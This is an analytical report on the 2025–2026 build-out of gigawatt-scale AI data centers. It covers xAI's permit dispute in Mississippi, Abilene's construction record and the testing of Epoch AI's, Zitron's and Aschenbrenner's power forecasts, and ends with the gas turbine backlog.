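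The legal question in Southaven is whether a turbine on a trailer counts as mobile. Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the turbines needed no permit because they were mobile, since each sat on a trailer, and temporary, since each would stay for less than 12 months. SELC argues that federal law treats them as stationary because they cannot move under their own power. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency moved to close this workaround, according to The AI Pulse (2026), a newsletter. The move had no visible effect on xAI's expansion at Southaven, which went from at least 27 turbines in December to more than twice as many in May.

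Mississippi approved a permanent power plant in March 2026. The permit covers 41 units totaling about 1.2 GW, separate from the temporary ones. SELC appealed the permit in April. By mid-May xAI had not installed any of the 41, so all the power from Southaven still came from trailers and other temporary units.

On April 14, the NAACP, a national civil rights organization, and its Mississippi branch sued xAI and a subsidiary under the Clean Air Act. The complaint alleges that the companies installed at least 27 turbines without permits between August and December 2025, and that these could emit about 1,700 tons of smog-forming nitrogen oxides a year (Stan 2026, *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*). The plaintiffs want pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution*,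 in Tom's Hardware, gives a later headline figure of over 5,000 tons a year. The increase is roughly in line with the larger number of turbines, since the alleged emissions are between 3 and 4 tons per megawatt in both cases. Both figures are for potential emissions, and the plaintiffs still have to prove their case.

In mid-May the NAACP asked for an emergency order to shut the turbines down. xAI replied that its data centers "cannot currently function" without them. The federal government then sided with xAI, trying to join the suit and end it. In October xAI supported the government's request that an appeals court pause the case. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Tells Court Military Uses Grok for Targeting* (2026) quotes xAI's brief, in which the company states that the American military relies on its AI model, Grok, "for targeting operations in an ongoing military conflict."

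District Judge Debra Brown has so far ruled mostly against xAI and the government. On October 19 she let the Justice Department join the case but rejected its claim that it could dismiss the suit on its own authority (The Dispute Index, *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit*, 2026). By October 24 the department had filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that it can end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30 Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources under Mississippi's air quality plan, and that citizen suits of this kind are constitutional.

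The October 30 decision removes xAI's main defense but does not settle whether it broke the law, as Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) points out. The companies also face a separate proposed class action over noise from the plant. In July they asked a federal court in Mississippi to throw out several of the claims, according to Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'*.

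### Whether other developers can repeat it

Other companies can easily copy xAI's approach of buying an empty warehouse and generating power nearby, and Cleanview reports that many have followed its example. Renting the turbines is harder, because one customer held two thirds of Solaris's order book and a second developer would have found much less left to rent.

The permits are the most doubtful part. Without the exemption, xAI could not lawfully have run its turbines before the March 2026 permit, five months after the first cluster started. The effect on the gigawatt date is harder to estimate, because xAI might have applied sooner under a stricter regulator. But if xAI had needed to wait for the 41 permitted units, it could hardly have reached a gigawatt in June, because none of them were in place a month earlier.

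Brown's ruling makes the exemption less useful to anyone else. She accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" xAI of its view, Stan reports, but held that the court did not have to follow that view. A developer in another state now has reason to doubt a similar assurance from local officials. Other courts need not agree with her, but the definition she applied comes from federal rules that Mississippi's plan adopts, so opponents can make the same argument in any state whose plan also adopts them.

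Against this, the courts have been much slower than the builders. Brown ruled 15 months after xAI received the exemption and more than four months after the site reached a gigawatt. Penalties alone might not deter a company with customers waiting, either. If a court counted one violation per turbine per day, a full year of maximum penalties for 27 turbines would come to:

27 × $124,426 × 365 = $1.23 billion

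Anthropic has agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month for computing capacity at the two Memphis sites, according to the S-1. On this rough count, a year of penalties would equal about one month of that revenue, although a court could count the violations differently. An order to switch off the turbines would be far more serious, since in May the site had no other source of power. The site was still running at the end of November. Few developers could expect the Justice Department to intervene on their behalf, so xAI's experience in court may be a poor guide to theirs.

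The exemption also lasted only 12 months. The turbines that xAI installed between August and December 2025 reach that limit between August and December 2026, after which they are no longer exempt even in the regulator's view. A developer in an equally accommodating state would therefore gain about a year in which to obtain permitted generators or a grid connection.

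## Stargate Abilene and the gigawatt sites forecast for 2026

The Stargate campus in Abilene got its power in a more conventional way than Colossus 2. According to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*, the campus's builder, Crusoe, applied for a permit for a 360 MW gas plant about five months before the White House announced Stargate. Texas approved the permit six days later, and Crusoe ordered the first ten turbines in December 2024.

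Abilene was also Edward Zitron's main example in *The AI Bubble's Impossible Promises*. The essay is undated, but it treats OpenAI's deal with the chipmaker AMD, announced on October 6, 2025, as fresh news. A month later, Epoch AI forecast that Abilene and four other sites would each reach a gigawatt by July 2026. The same measurements can therefore be used to test both Zitron's pessimism and Epoch AI's optimism over the same period.

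### Zitron's case in October 2025

By Zitron's count, OpenAI had promised 23 to 26 GW of data centers through Stargate and its deals with AMD and Nvidia. At Abilene, its flagship site, two of the eight buildings had opened, and he was not confident that both were working.

He said the site had a 200 MW substation and that a gas plant of about 350 MW might be ready by the end of the year. The plant's turbines were expensive to run and were not the best kind. An analyst he cited said the best ones would take seven years to arrive. To run all eight buildings, the site needed a second substation, of 1 GW and with five transformers. His sources told him that the landowner, Lancium, had only recently broken ground on it.

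Money could not solve this, he argued, because transformers and the special steel that goes into them were scarce. Power infrastructure for a gigawatt site takes two to four years even if everything goes smoothly. He concluded that Abilene would not have enough power until 2027 at best, and that the large substation was very unlikely before 2028. Until then the site would have 550 MW, enough in his estimate for 370 to 460 MW of IT power. He does not show the calculation, but a PUE between 1.2 and 1.5 gives almost the same range:

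550 MW ÷ 1.5 = 367 MW

550 MW ÷ 1.2 = 458 MW

He mistook facility power for IT power, so he concluded that the site was about two thirds short, when it was short by about half. That was still a large gap, and he named the piece of equipment that would have to close it.

### The record at Abilene

Epoch AI gives the following dates. Facility power is 147 MW per building.

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Facility power |
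|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | 147 MW |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | 294 MW |
| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | 588 MW |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | 882 MW |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | 1,176 MW |

The September 2026 figure is the most reliable because Oracle gave it on an earnings call. The May date is less reliable because Epoch AI estimated it by allowing the third and fourth buildings another month after Oracle's April post. Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported in June that these two buildings were still not online, so they may have started somewhat later than the table shows.

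The November date is an extrapolation. In March 2026, Building 8 looked about as finished as Building 3 had in September 2025. At the time, Epoch AI expected Building 3 to open seven months after that stage, which put Building 8's opening in early November. Epoch AI has since moved Building 3's opening to May 23, almost eight months after the September image, and the same reasoning now gives November 18 for Building 8. Oracle gave no date for the last two buildings. It seems reasonable to treat 618 MW as confirmed and 824 MW as the best estimate.

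The official completion date also moved. In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) expected to finish all eight buildings in mid-2026. In December 2025, Oracle rejected a Bloomberg report of delays from labor and material shortages and said Abilene was on track, according to Grid Status' *Hype or Hyperscale*. On March 10, 2026, Oracle called any claim of a delay at the site inaccurate, according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed*. Seventeen days later, Crusoe (2026) gave the end of 2026 as the new completion date. If the last two buildings opened in November, the campus was four or five months behind the original schedule.

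### Which parts of the argument held

Zitron's forecast for the large substation was wrong by well over a year. Epoch AI judged the substation nearly complete in an image from January 15, 2026, and complete by late July. An image cannot show whether a substation is delivering power, but the six buildings Oracle had handed over by September need 882 MW at full load, and the old substation and the gas plant could supply only about 560 MW. Unless those buildings were running far below capacity, the large substation was already in use.

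His estimate of two to four years for this kind of work may still have been right, but he probably started counting too late. A substation that broke ground in the autumn of 2025 could hardly have looked nearly finished by mid-January, so work must have begun earlier than his sources believed. Crusoe had announced a 1.2 GW grid connection in March 2025, and someone would have had to order the transformers long before they arrived. His sources also told him the existing 200 MW substation was only a couple of months old, while Epoch AI dates it to 2022, with an expansion in 2024.

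He was right about mid-2026, when the campus had only half its capacity, but it is less clear whether power caused the delay. The gas plant and Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, and 560 MW would have been nearly enough for four buildings. Yet around the end of April, Zitron's *How OpenAI Kills Oracle* reported, citing his own sources, that Building 3 had hardly any computing equipment. In July, contractors were still fitting out Buildings 5 to 8, although the new substation looked finished. This suggests that fit-out and chip installation were the slower steps. Power could still have contributed, because a developer who expects power in August has little reason to install chips in May.

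The estimate of 370 to 460 MW also held up well for what the site could run without the new substation. According to Epoch AI, IT power reached 412 MW and stayed there through July. Like Dylan Patel's generator count at Colossus 1, the estimate measured the existing supply well but was a poor guide to supply after the next large piece of equipment arrived.

Zitron made much the same mistake in the spring of 2026. With two buildings running, he wrote that there was no way Abilene would be finished before April 2027. Crusoe was working on the other six at the same time, so the number already open was little guide to how soon the rest would follow. Oracle had delivered four of the six by September 10.

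He was right that people confuse IT power with facility power, even though he reversed the two for Abilene. Crusoe's 2025 announcement gives "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight. That is six times the power for four times the buildings, because the first figure is IT power and the second is facility power. Epoch AI seems to have made a similar mistake when it described the 200 MW substation as enough for the first two buildings. Those buildings have 206 MW of IT power but need 294 MW at full load, so they depended on the gas turbines whenever they ran near capacity.

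The cost claim also held up. Cleanview estimates that a typical data center costs $9 to 11 billion per gigawatt without its chips. Crusoe's chief executive told Stanford students that his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including the gas plants. At Abilene, though, the gas plant was meant to be the main supply only temporarily. An Oracle fact sheet (2025) said it would eventually serve as backup, in place of diesel generators. The two substations together provide 1.2 GW, just above the 1,176 MW that the eight buildings need. Zitron was therefore wrong to write in 2026 that the campus could not run without both the gas plant and the new substation.

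### The dropped expansion

OpenAI had planned to expand the campus to about 2.1 GW. On March 6, Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (2026) reported that the companies had dropped the plan after talks dragged on over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect," but it discussed the existing campus and its wider agreement with OpenAI and did not say what had happened to the expansion lease.

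Power was among the reasons other outlets gave. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Oracle stop expanding their flagship data center in Texas* reports that both companies passed on the expansion because the extra power would not be available for at least a year. The Information found that OpenAI had declined the space several weeks before the news broke, and that Oracle then considered expanding for another customer but gave up. Tom's Hardware adds that winter weather disrupted the liquid cooling and took several buildings offline for days. Lenders may also have influenced the decision. Zitron cites a Wall Street Journal report that they were uncomfortable financing more capacity for Oracle. OpenAI's Sachin Katti, who manages its computing supply, said only that the company had chosen to put the capacity elsewhere.

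These explanations are compatible. A year's wait for power mattered more than usual because Nvidia was due to release its next generation of chips, Rubin, in the second half of 2026. OpenAI would have committed to the older Blackwell chips for buildings that could not run until Rubin was on sale. Epoch AI estimates that the eight existing buildings provide about 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt of IT power, and that the expansion site, which it expects to use Rubin chips, would provide about 2,200.

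On March 27, Crusoe announced Microsoft as the site's tenant. Nvidia had earlier paid Crusoe a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about leasing it, Tom's Hardware reports. The two planned buildings will each have 336 MW of IT power, and they will share their own 900 MW power plant. Crusoe expects to energize the first building in mid-2027. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion*, which uses dates from a regulatory filing, lists the two buildings as expected to be operating in September and November 2027.

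Microsoft accepted a wait at least as long as the one that had reportedly put OpenAI off. The lack of power contributed to the change of tenant but did not stop construction, so a forecast of total American capacity would hardly need to change. The consequences for OpenAI may be greater. Reuters' *Oracle and OpenAI drop Texas data center expansion plan* cites a source who said that another campus would supply the capacity instead. But none of the other Stargate sites was running in April, and Epoch AI projected that most of them would not be complete until late 2028.

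### Five sites, five late dates

On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI named five sites that would likely pass 1 GW of facility power in 2026 and gave a month for each. The table compares those months with Epoch AI's current estimates.

| Site | Forecast for 1 GW | Best estimate of actual date | Slippage |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | January 2026 | March 23, 2026 | 2 months |
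| Colossus 2, Memphis (xAI) | February 2026 | June 15, 2026, or some weeks earlier | up to 4 months |
| Fayetteville, Georgia (Microsoft) | March 2026 | not reached, and no further growth projected | more than 8 months so far |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | May 2026 | between January and July 2027 (projected) | 8 to 14 months |
| Abilene, Texas (Oracle, for OpenAI) | July 2026 | November 2026 (unconfirmed) | about 4 months |

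All five forecasts were too early. By July 2026 only New Carlisle and Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, and by the start of December Abilene probably had too. The median delay is about four months, which is large given that Epoch AI was forecasting only two to eight months ahead. Measured from the date of the forecast, the three sites that reached a gigawatt took between 1.4 and 2.2 times as long as predicted.

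The New Carlisle date comes from Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle*, which estimates that five more buildings raised the site's IT power from 626 MW to 910 MW on March 23. At Epoch AI's usual PUE of 1.2 for Amazon, that is 1,092 MW of facility power, and any PUE above 1.1 would put the site over a gigawatt. Epoch AI is again checking its own forecast, and it estimated the date from how long earlier buildings had taken. But Cleanview also concluded from satellite images that New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March.

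Epoch AI's forecast for Fayetteville was wrong mainly about the site's size. According to its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, the last two of the site's four buildings started in June 2026, bringing it to 636 MW of IT power. That is 763 MW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2, or 890 MW at 1.4. Epoch AI had called the site "borderline", and an error this large is within the normal range of its method. Two more buildings are under construction on the campus, but Epoch AI does not know whether Microsoft will use them.

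Counting sites that cross a threshold makes the forecast look worse than it was. If all five had reached a gigawatt by July, they would have had at least 5 GW of facility power between them. At the end of that month, they had:

1,092 (New Carlisle) + 1,135 (Colossus 2) + 763 (Fayetteville) + 442 (Prometheus) + 588 (Abilene) = 4,020 MW

This sum uses a PUE of 1.2 for every site except Abilene. It is about 80% of the minimum that the forecast implied, although only two of the five sites had reached 1 GW. On the figures that Epoch AI published in late November, the same sum is about 5.5 GW. The combined total therefore passed 5 GW roughly four months late, close to the median delay for single sites. Epoch AI's forecast was a few months off on capacity, whereas Zitron had forecast no gigawatt sites at all.

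### Where power was the cause

New Carlisle, which runs on grid power, reached a gigawatt before Abilene did. Cleanview thinks this casts doubt on OpenAI's decision to build its own power plants for speed. The two sites are fair to compare because their builders broke ground within four months of each other. But Colossus 2, which had no grid power, reached a gigawatt only 472 days after land clearing, compared with 773 for New Carlisle and an estimated 884 for Abilene. The fastest and slowest of the three sites therefore both used on-site generation. xAI also started Colossus 2 with a finished warehouse, so power explains only part of its lead.

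Power clearly held up Prometheus. Meta has put many of the site's servers in quick-to-build weatherproof tents and planned separate gas plants to supply them. Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus* describes an infrared drone video from August 31, 2026, in which four of the six southern tents were giving off heat. The gas plant next to them was running at about 139 MW of its 200 MW capacity. Both shares are about two thirds, as one would expect if the tents were starting up as fast as the turbines. Twelve more tents to the north looked complete, but none of them had a working power plant.

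Epoch AI expected six of the twelve tents to start by November 30, and its late November total of 676 MW of IT power includes them. That date comes from planning documents and has not yet been confirmed by aerial imagery. The other six depend on a plant due in the third quarter of 2028, almost two years after the tents looked finished.

Part of the apparent delay at Prometheus comes from a correction. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed five ordinary data centers and a tent that it had wrongly counted as part of the AI site. The rest can be split roughly between construction and power. If every tent that looked complete at the end of August had also had electricity, the site would have had about 830 MW of IT power:

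830 MW × 1.2 = 996 MW

Prometheus would then have been at almost exactly a gigawatt three to four months after the forecast date, a delay similar to those at Abilene and Colossus 2. At the same PUE, Epoch AI now expects it to reach a gigawatt in July 2027, so the missing gas plants account for about ten more months of delay. The estimate assumes that tents that look finished from above also have their chips installed, and some may not.

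## The 2024 objections to 10 and 100 gigawatt clusters

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay in which he argued that AI would match or exceed people at almost all tasks by 2027. He expected the largest training cluster to grow tenfold every two years, needing 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030, more than a fifth of American electricity production. A delay of a few months, like those at the first gigawatt sites, hardly matters to a forecast of such rapid growth. Critics rejected the 10 and 100 GW projections almost at once.

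### Aschenbrenner's schedule

The numbers come from the chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, and Aschenbrenner called them back-of-the-envelope calculations. He started from the cluster that trained OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2022, which he treated as equivalent to about 10,000 H100 chips. He assumed that computing capacity would grow tenfold every two years and that each H100-equivalent would need 1 kilowatt throughout. That kilowatt includes cooling, so his figures are for facility power.

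| Year | Forecast computing capacity (H100-equivalents) | Forecast power | Largest site by IT power, Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | 10 MW | – |
| 2024 | 100,000 | 100 MW | 237 MW |
| 2026 | 1 million | 1 GW | 1,246 MW |
| 2028 | 10 million | 10 GW | 2,263 MW (planned) |
| 2030 | 100 million | 100 GW | no larger site tracked |

The first figure was too low. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, puts GPT-4's cluster at 22 MW.

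Aschenbrenner expected power to be the biggest constraint on supply, and his answer was natural gas. The Marcellus and Utica shale fields around Pennsylvania produce about 36 billion cubic feet a day. He calculated that this would run almost 150 GW of ordinary generators, or 250 GW of combined-cycle plants, which also use the heat of the exhaust. He concluded that 1,200 new wells could supply a 100 GW cluster, and that 40 rigs could drill them in less than a year. His own inputs give a higher number. At 0.01 billion cubic feet a day per new well:

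Combined-cycle plants: (100 ÷ 250) × 36 ÷ 0.01 = 1,440 wells

Ordinary generators: (100 ÷ 150) × 36 ÷ 0.01 = 2,400 wells

Forty rigs, each drilling three wells a month, would finish in 12 to 20 months. The correction weakens his argument only slightly, because fuel would still not be the main obstacle.

He called the turbines the harder part. He priced 100 GW of gas plants at about $100 billion and wrote that a combined-cycle plant takes about two years to build. He considered fuel and money as constraints but did not compare the number of turbines needed with what manufacturers can make. Epoch AI noted in a 2024 study of AI scaling that the United States added a net 250 GW of gas power between 2000 and 2010, or 25 GW a year. At that rate, adding enough gas power for one 100 GW cluster would take four years.

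### What the critics denied

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder replied later in June, in Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024). She agreed that AI would soon outsmart people, but thought Aschenbrenner had underestimated the limits set by energy and data. She pointed out that a ten-gigawatt cluster by 2028 would also require building about ten new power plants.

Her main argument was that a manufacturer can't make much more of any advanced product unless the suppliers of every component also make more. Each supplier needs people to approve plans and move materials, and she argued that anything people have to do is slow. Her example was CERN, the European physics laboratory, which spent years and $20 million just planning its next collider.

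She concluded that nobody in touch with reality could expect "a 100-gigawatt supercomputing cluster and a robot work force within six years." This amounts to a prediction that the two would not both exist by June 2030. A lack of robots would be enough to make it true, and only the 100 GW part can be checked against data center records. She did not deny that a 1 GW site was possible in 2026. She was clearly skeptical about 10 GW in 2028 but never said it could not happen.

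Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the nuclear operator Constellation Energy, made a more specific objection that September. OpenAI had proposed 5 GW data centers to the White House, and Energy Connects' *OpenAI Pitched White House on Unprecedented Data Center Buildout* reports that Dominguez had heard of plans for five to seven of them. Fortune (2024) quotes him as saying, "I don't believe it's feasible as an engineer." He added that it was certainly not possible in time to serve national security. It isn't clear whether he meant one site or the whole program of 25 to 35 GW, and he didn't give a year.

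Nothing has proved him wrong yet. Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, is the most likely to do so. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta designed it for 5 GW, with the first 2 GW due by 2030. Epoch AI expects 1,632 MW of IT power there in 2028, or about 2 GW of facility power at a PUE of 1.2. The first phase may therefore finish well before 2030, but it would still be less than half of 5 GW.

Some critics of the essay did not discuss power. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued in the online journal Lawfare that language models could not reason, would run short of good training data and would keep making things up. These objections address the same forecast but do not concern physical constraints, so the record of the build-out is not evidence for or against them.

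### The 2026 step

Aschenbrenner was right about 2026. According to Epoch AI's figures, by late November Colossus 2 had exceeded his forecast for both facility power (about 1.5 to 1.7 GW) and computing capacity (nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents). He expected a cluster to cost tens of billions of dollars, and a site of this size costs about $47 billion at Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power.

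His forecast does not earn full credit because it was for training clusters, and a company need not use a whole site to train one model. Epoch AI lists three users for Colossus 2 (Anthropic, the software company Cursor and xAI's owner). In August 2025, EPRI estimated that the largest training runs were using only 100 to 150 MW. His 2026 step is therefore correct about the size of a site, but it has not been shown to be correct about the size of a training run.

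Someone who applied Hossenfelder's general argument to 2026 would probably have been too pessimistic, because builders reached a gigawatt partly by using what already existed. xAI used an empty warehouse and rented turbines, so it did not have to wait for every supplier to expand. But a stock of existing equipment large enough for a few gigawatt sites may be far too small for a 100 GW one, and her point about components is much stronger at that scale.

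### Extrapolating to 2028 and 2030

If the single-site record for IT power keeps doubling every ten months from Colossus 2's late November figure, then:

End of 2028 (25 months): 1.246 GW × 2^(25/10) = 7.0 GW

End of 2030 (49 months): 1.246 GW × 2^(49/10) = 37 GW

Starting from New Carlisle's 1.04 GW, the record in early November, would change the results somewhat, to about 6 and 31 GW. The doubling time matters much more. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for it is 8 to 13 months, and the table also includes 20 months, for reasons explained below. Facility power again assumes a PUE of 1.2 to 1.4.

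| Doubling time | IT power, end of 2028 | Facility power, end of 2028 | IT power, end of 2030 | Facility power, end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 10.9 GW | 13–15 GW | 87 GW | 104–122 GW |
| 10 months | 7.0 GW | 8.5–9.9 GW | 37 GW | 45–52 GW |
| 13 months | 4.7 GW | 5.7–6.6 GW | 17 GW | 20–24 GW |
| 20 months | 3.0 GW | 3.6–4.1 GW | 6.8 GW | 8.2–9.5 GW |

On the central trend, Aschenbrenner's figure of 10 GW in 2028 is nearly right, because he was counting facility power. His figure of 100 GW in 2030 is about twice what the trend gives. Hossenfelder's deadline is six months earlier, in June 2030, when the same trend gives 29 to 34 GW of facility power. For a single site to prove her wrong, the record for power at one site would have to double about every seven months until then.

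The trend may not last. It rests on only six records, and two of them were New Carlisle beating its own earlier record. The sites now under construction point to slower growth. The largest that Epoch AI tracks, Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, should reach 2,263 MW of IT power in the second quarter of 2028, when the trend would give about 4,200 MW. Growth from 1,246 MW to 2,263 MW by then would mean doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI found the same doubling time when it fitted a separate line to its projected sites, but considers this at most weak evidence of a slowdown.

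These plans call for some caution because they leave out sites that nobody has started yet. At the pace of Colossus 2, such a site could still reach a gigawatt of facility power before the end of 2028. Reaching 10 GW by then seems less plausible, since that is nearly four times the facility power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin and would take about 450 turbines of the average size that xAI used for Colossus 2. A single site with 3 to 5 GW of facility power by the end of 2028 seems more likely than one with 10 GW, and a single 100 GW site by mid-2030 seems very unlikely.

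Aschenbrenner's forecast of computing capacity has so far been more accurate than his forecast of power. He forecast tenfold growth every two years, or a doubling about every 7.2 months, and Epoch AI finds that the largest computing capacity at a single site has doubled every 7 months since August 2024. Power has grown more slowly because chips have become more efficient. If computing capacity doubles every 7 months and power every 10, computing capacity per watt improves by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI estimates directly for AI hardware in *AI energy use*.

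Aschenbrenner assumed a fixed 1 kilowatt per H100-equivalent, which did not allow for gains in chip efficiency. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's Rubin chips to provide 2,200 H100-equivalents per megawatt. At that rate, the 10 million H100-equivalents he forecast for 2028 would need about 4.5 GW of IT power, or 5.5 to 6.4 GW including cooling. A cluster could therefore meet his computing forecast while using much less power than he predicted. Meeting it would still be difficult, since Fairwater Wisconsin would have only about 5 million H100-equivalents even if Microsoft filled the whole site with Rubin chips.

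Failing to reach 100 GW would also weaken Aschenbrenner's wider argument less than Hossenfelder's reply suggests. He thought a cluster costing about $100 billion or less would pretty likely be enough for human-level AI, and that the trillion-dollar cluster might be used for what came afterward. At $38 billion per gigawatt, Fairwater Wisconsin would cost about $86 billion, close to the $100 billion figure. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's view of what human-level AI requires would have little reason to change the expected date if the 100 GW cluster isn't built by 2030.

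### If a cluster can span several sites

All of this treats a cluster as a single site. Aschenbrenner noted in a footnote that finding the power would be a lot easier if developers could spread the cluster over 100 locations. They can do this because training already splits the data into batches. Each site processes its share of a batch, then the sites exchange results and update the model.

Transferring data is a bigger difficulty than distance when training a model across several data centers. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI considered a hypothetical 11,000 km fiber loop connecting the major American data centers, and calculated that distance would add a delay of about 0.11 seconds per update. For a model with 16 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), one current network switch would need about five seconds to transfer the data for each update, although developers can add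 more switches and fiber. EPRI reports that Google has already trained its Gemini models across data centers in several metropolitan areas.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* proposes placing smaller sites near power plants that each have a few hundred megawatts to spare, and works through a 10 GW example with about a dozen sites. However, it concludes that developers will probably build multi-gigawatt sites first.

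How much power could one company link together? Epoch AI estimates that AI data centers worldwide had about 30 GW of capacity at the end of 2025, and EPRI expects growth of 60 to 70% a year. Suppose that half of the capacity is in the United States, as EPRI assumes. Suppose also that the largest company holds a third of the American share and can put 80% of it into one training run, as Epoch AI assumed in 2024. Then:

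End of 2028: 30 GW × (1.6 to 1.7)³ × 0.5 × 0.26 = 16 to 19 GW

End of 2030: 30 GW × (1.6 to 1.7)⁵ × 0.5 × 0.26 = 41 to 55 GW

On this reading, the 2028 step looks achievable, but the 2030 step still falls short by about half. The assumptions are generous because one company would have to devote most of its data centers to a single model.

Hossenfelder had a single compact machine in mind, because data has to travel further in a larger one, but her argument about components doesn't depend on that. A company that spreads 100 GW over a hundred places still has to buy enough turbines, transformers and chips for 100 GW. Splitting a cluster up does help with local limits, such as the capacity of one substation or opposition from one town, so it answers most of what Dominguez said if he meant a single site.

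### How more careful forecasts have fared

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how much power a developer could obtain by 2030. It concluded that single campuses of 1 to 5 GW were likely possible and that a local supply above 10 GW was unlikely. For comparison, it cited Northern Virginia, where nearly 300 data centers together had about 5 GW and might have 10 GW by 2030. For a network of linked sites, it gave a range of 2 to 45 GW, with a central estimate of 8 GW.

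The study also estimated what a typical leading training run would need in 2030. It started from Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model trained on a 27 MW cluster, and assumed that the largest runs would use 5,000 times as much computation. Without any gains in efficiency that would take 135 GW, not far from Aschenbrenner's figure. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as efficient, less precise arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long:

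27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) = 5.6 GW

Epoch AI rounded this to 6 GW. Most of the gap between 6 and 100 GW therefore comes from different assumptions about efficiency and how long a training run lasts, and very little from disagreement about how fast AI would grow.

The range for single campuses has held up so far. A campus reached the low end in 2026, and the 2.7 GW of facility power planned for Fairwater Wisconsin is near the middle. But if the ten-month trend continues, some site will pass 5 GW of facility power in the spring of 2028.

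EPRI and Epoch AI were less optimistic about the near term in 2025. They expected the largest training runs to need 1 to 2 GW by 2028 and 4 to 16 GW by 2030, and they were unsure whether 10 GW would be feasible by then even with linked sites. A site large enough for the 2028 figure existed by mid-2026. RAND, a policy research organization, similarly forecast in early 2025 that training would need up to 1 GW in one location by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*. A 1 GW site also existed about two years earlier than RAND's date. Both forecasts were for training runs, though, and the existence of a site that large doesn't mean anyone has used all of it for one run.

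By contrast, Anthropic, a major buyer of data center capacity, expected in 2025 that training the most advanced models would require 5 GW data centers in 2028. That is nearly twice the capacity the largest tracked site is due to have by then.

The careful forecasts were most wrong about total capacity. In 2024, Epoch AI's central estimate for all American AI data centers in 2030 was about 30 GW. In late November 2026, the 99 sites in its database, most of them American, had 20.4 GW of facility power. The database covers an estimated 46% of world capacity, which suggests a world total of around 44 GW. If half to three quarters of that is in the United States, the country already has 22 to 33 GW.

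EPRI also started from a low figure. It assumed that the world had 10 GW in 2025, but Epoch AI later estimated three times as much for the end of that year. In 2024, Epoch AI had assumed that the power supply would grow no faster than utilities and independent analysts forecast, and had called that assumption conservative.

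## The gas turbine backlog and the faster substitutes

Leopold Aschenbrenner's plan for a 100 GW cluster relied on natural gas, but he did not ask how many gas turbines manufacturers could make. Critics of fast build-outs now start with that question. *AI for AI* (Crosier, Onghai and Sircar, 2026) puts the lead time for a new gas turbine at five to seven years, so one ordered at the end of 2026 would arrive between late 2031 and late 2033.

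### The queue for large turbines

Three companies, GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi, make about 85% of the world's gas turbines. In autumn 2025, GE Vernova reported 62 GW of orders and reservations (GE Vernova, 2025). By the end of June 2026 the total was 116 GW (GE Vernova, 2026), and the company was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci, 2026). In the second quarter it signed agreements for 20 GW and shipped 3 GW. Jaffe (2026) gives backlogs of 69 GW for Siemens Energy and 35 GW for Mitsubishi's large models.

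The 2031 date fits the company's production plans. GE Vernova expects an annual output of 20 GW from the third quarter of 2026, 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. If output rises steadily between those dates, production from July 2026 to the end of 2030 will be:

10 + 22 + 24 + 27 + 30 = 113 GW

This is just short of the 116 GW that customers have already claimed.

However, much of the queue consists of reservations, which hold a place in the production schedule but are not yet firm orders. At the end of March, only 44 GW of the 100 GW total was firm, according to MarketBeat (2026). GE Vernova could build 44 GW in a little over two years. The wait also depends on the manufacturer. In the spring, S&P Global reported that Siemens Energy was booked out until its 2028 fiscal year and that places for 2029 and 2030 were filling quickly. A buyer could therefore still hope for delivery in three or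 four years, while waits of five to seven years were at the slow end of the market.

### Types of generator

A simple-cycle plant burns gas in a turbine and lets the hot exhaust escape. A combined-cycle plant uses the exhaust to make steam that drives a second turbine. It gets more electricity from the same fuel but takes longer to build. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025) gives 36 to 48 months from order to operation for large combined-cycle turbines and 18 to 24 months for small simple-cycle ones. Many of the small ones are aeroderivative, meaning they are adapted from jet engines. Epoch AI found a few examples in government data where these cost over 50% more than combined-cycle plants.

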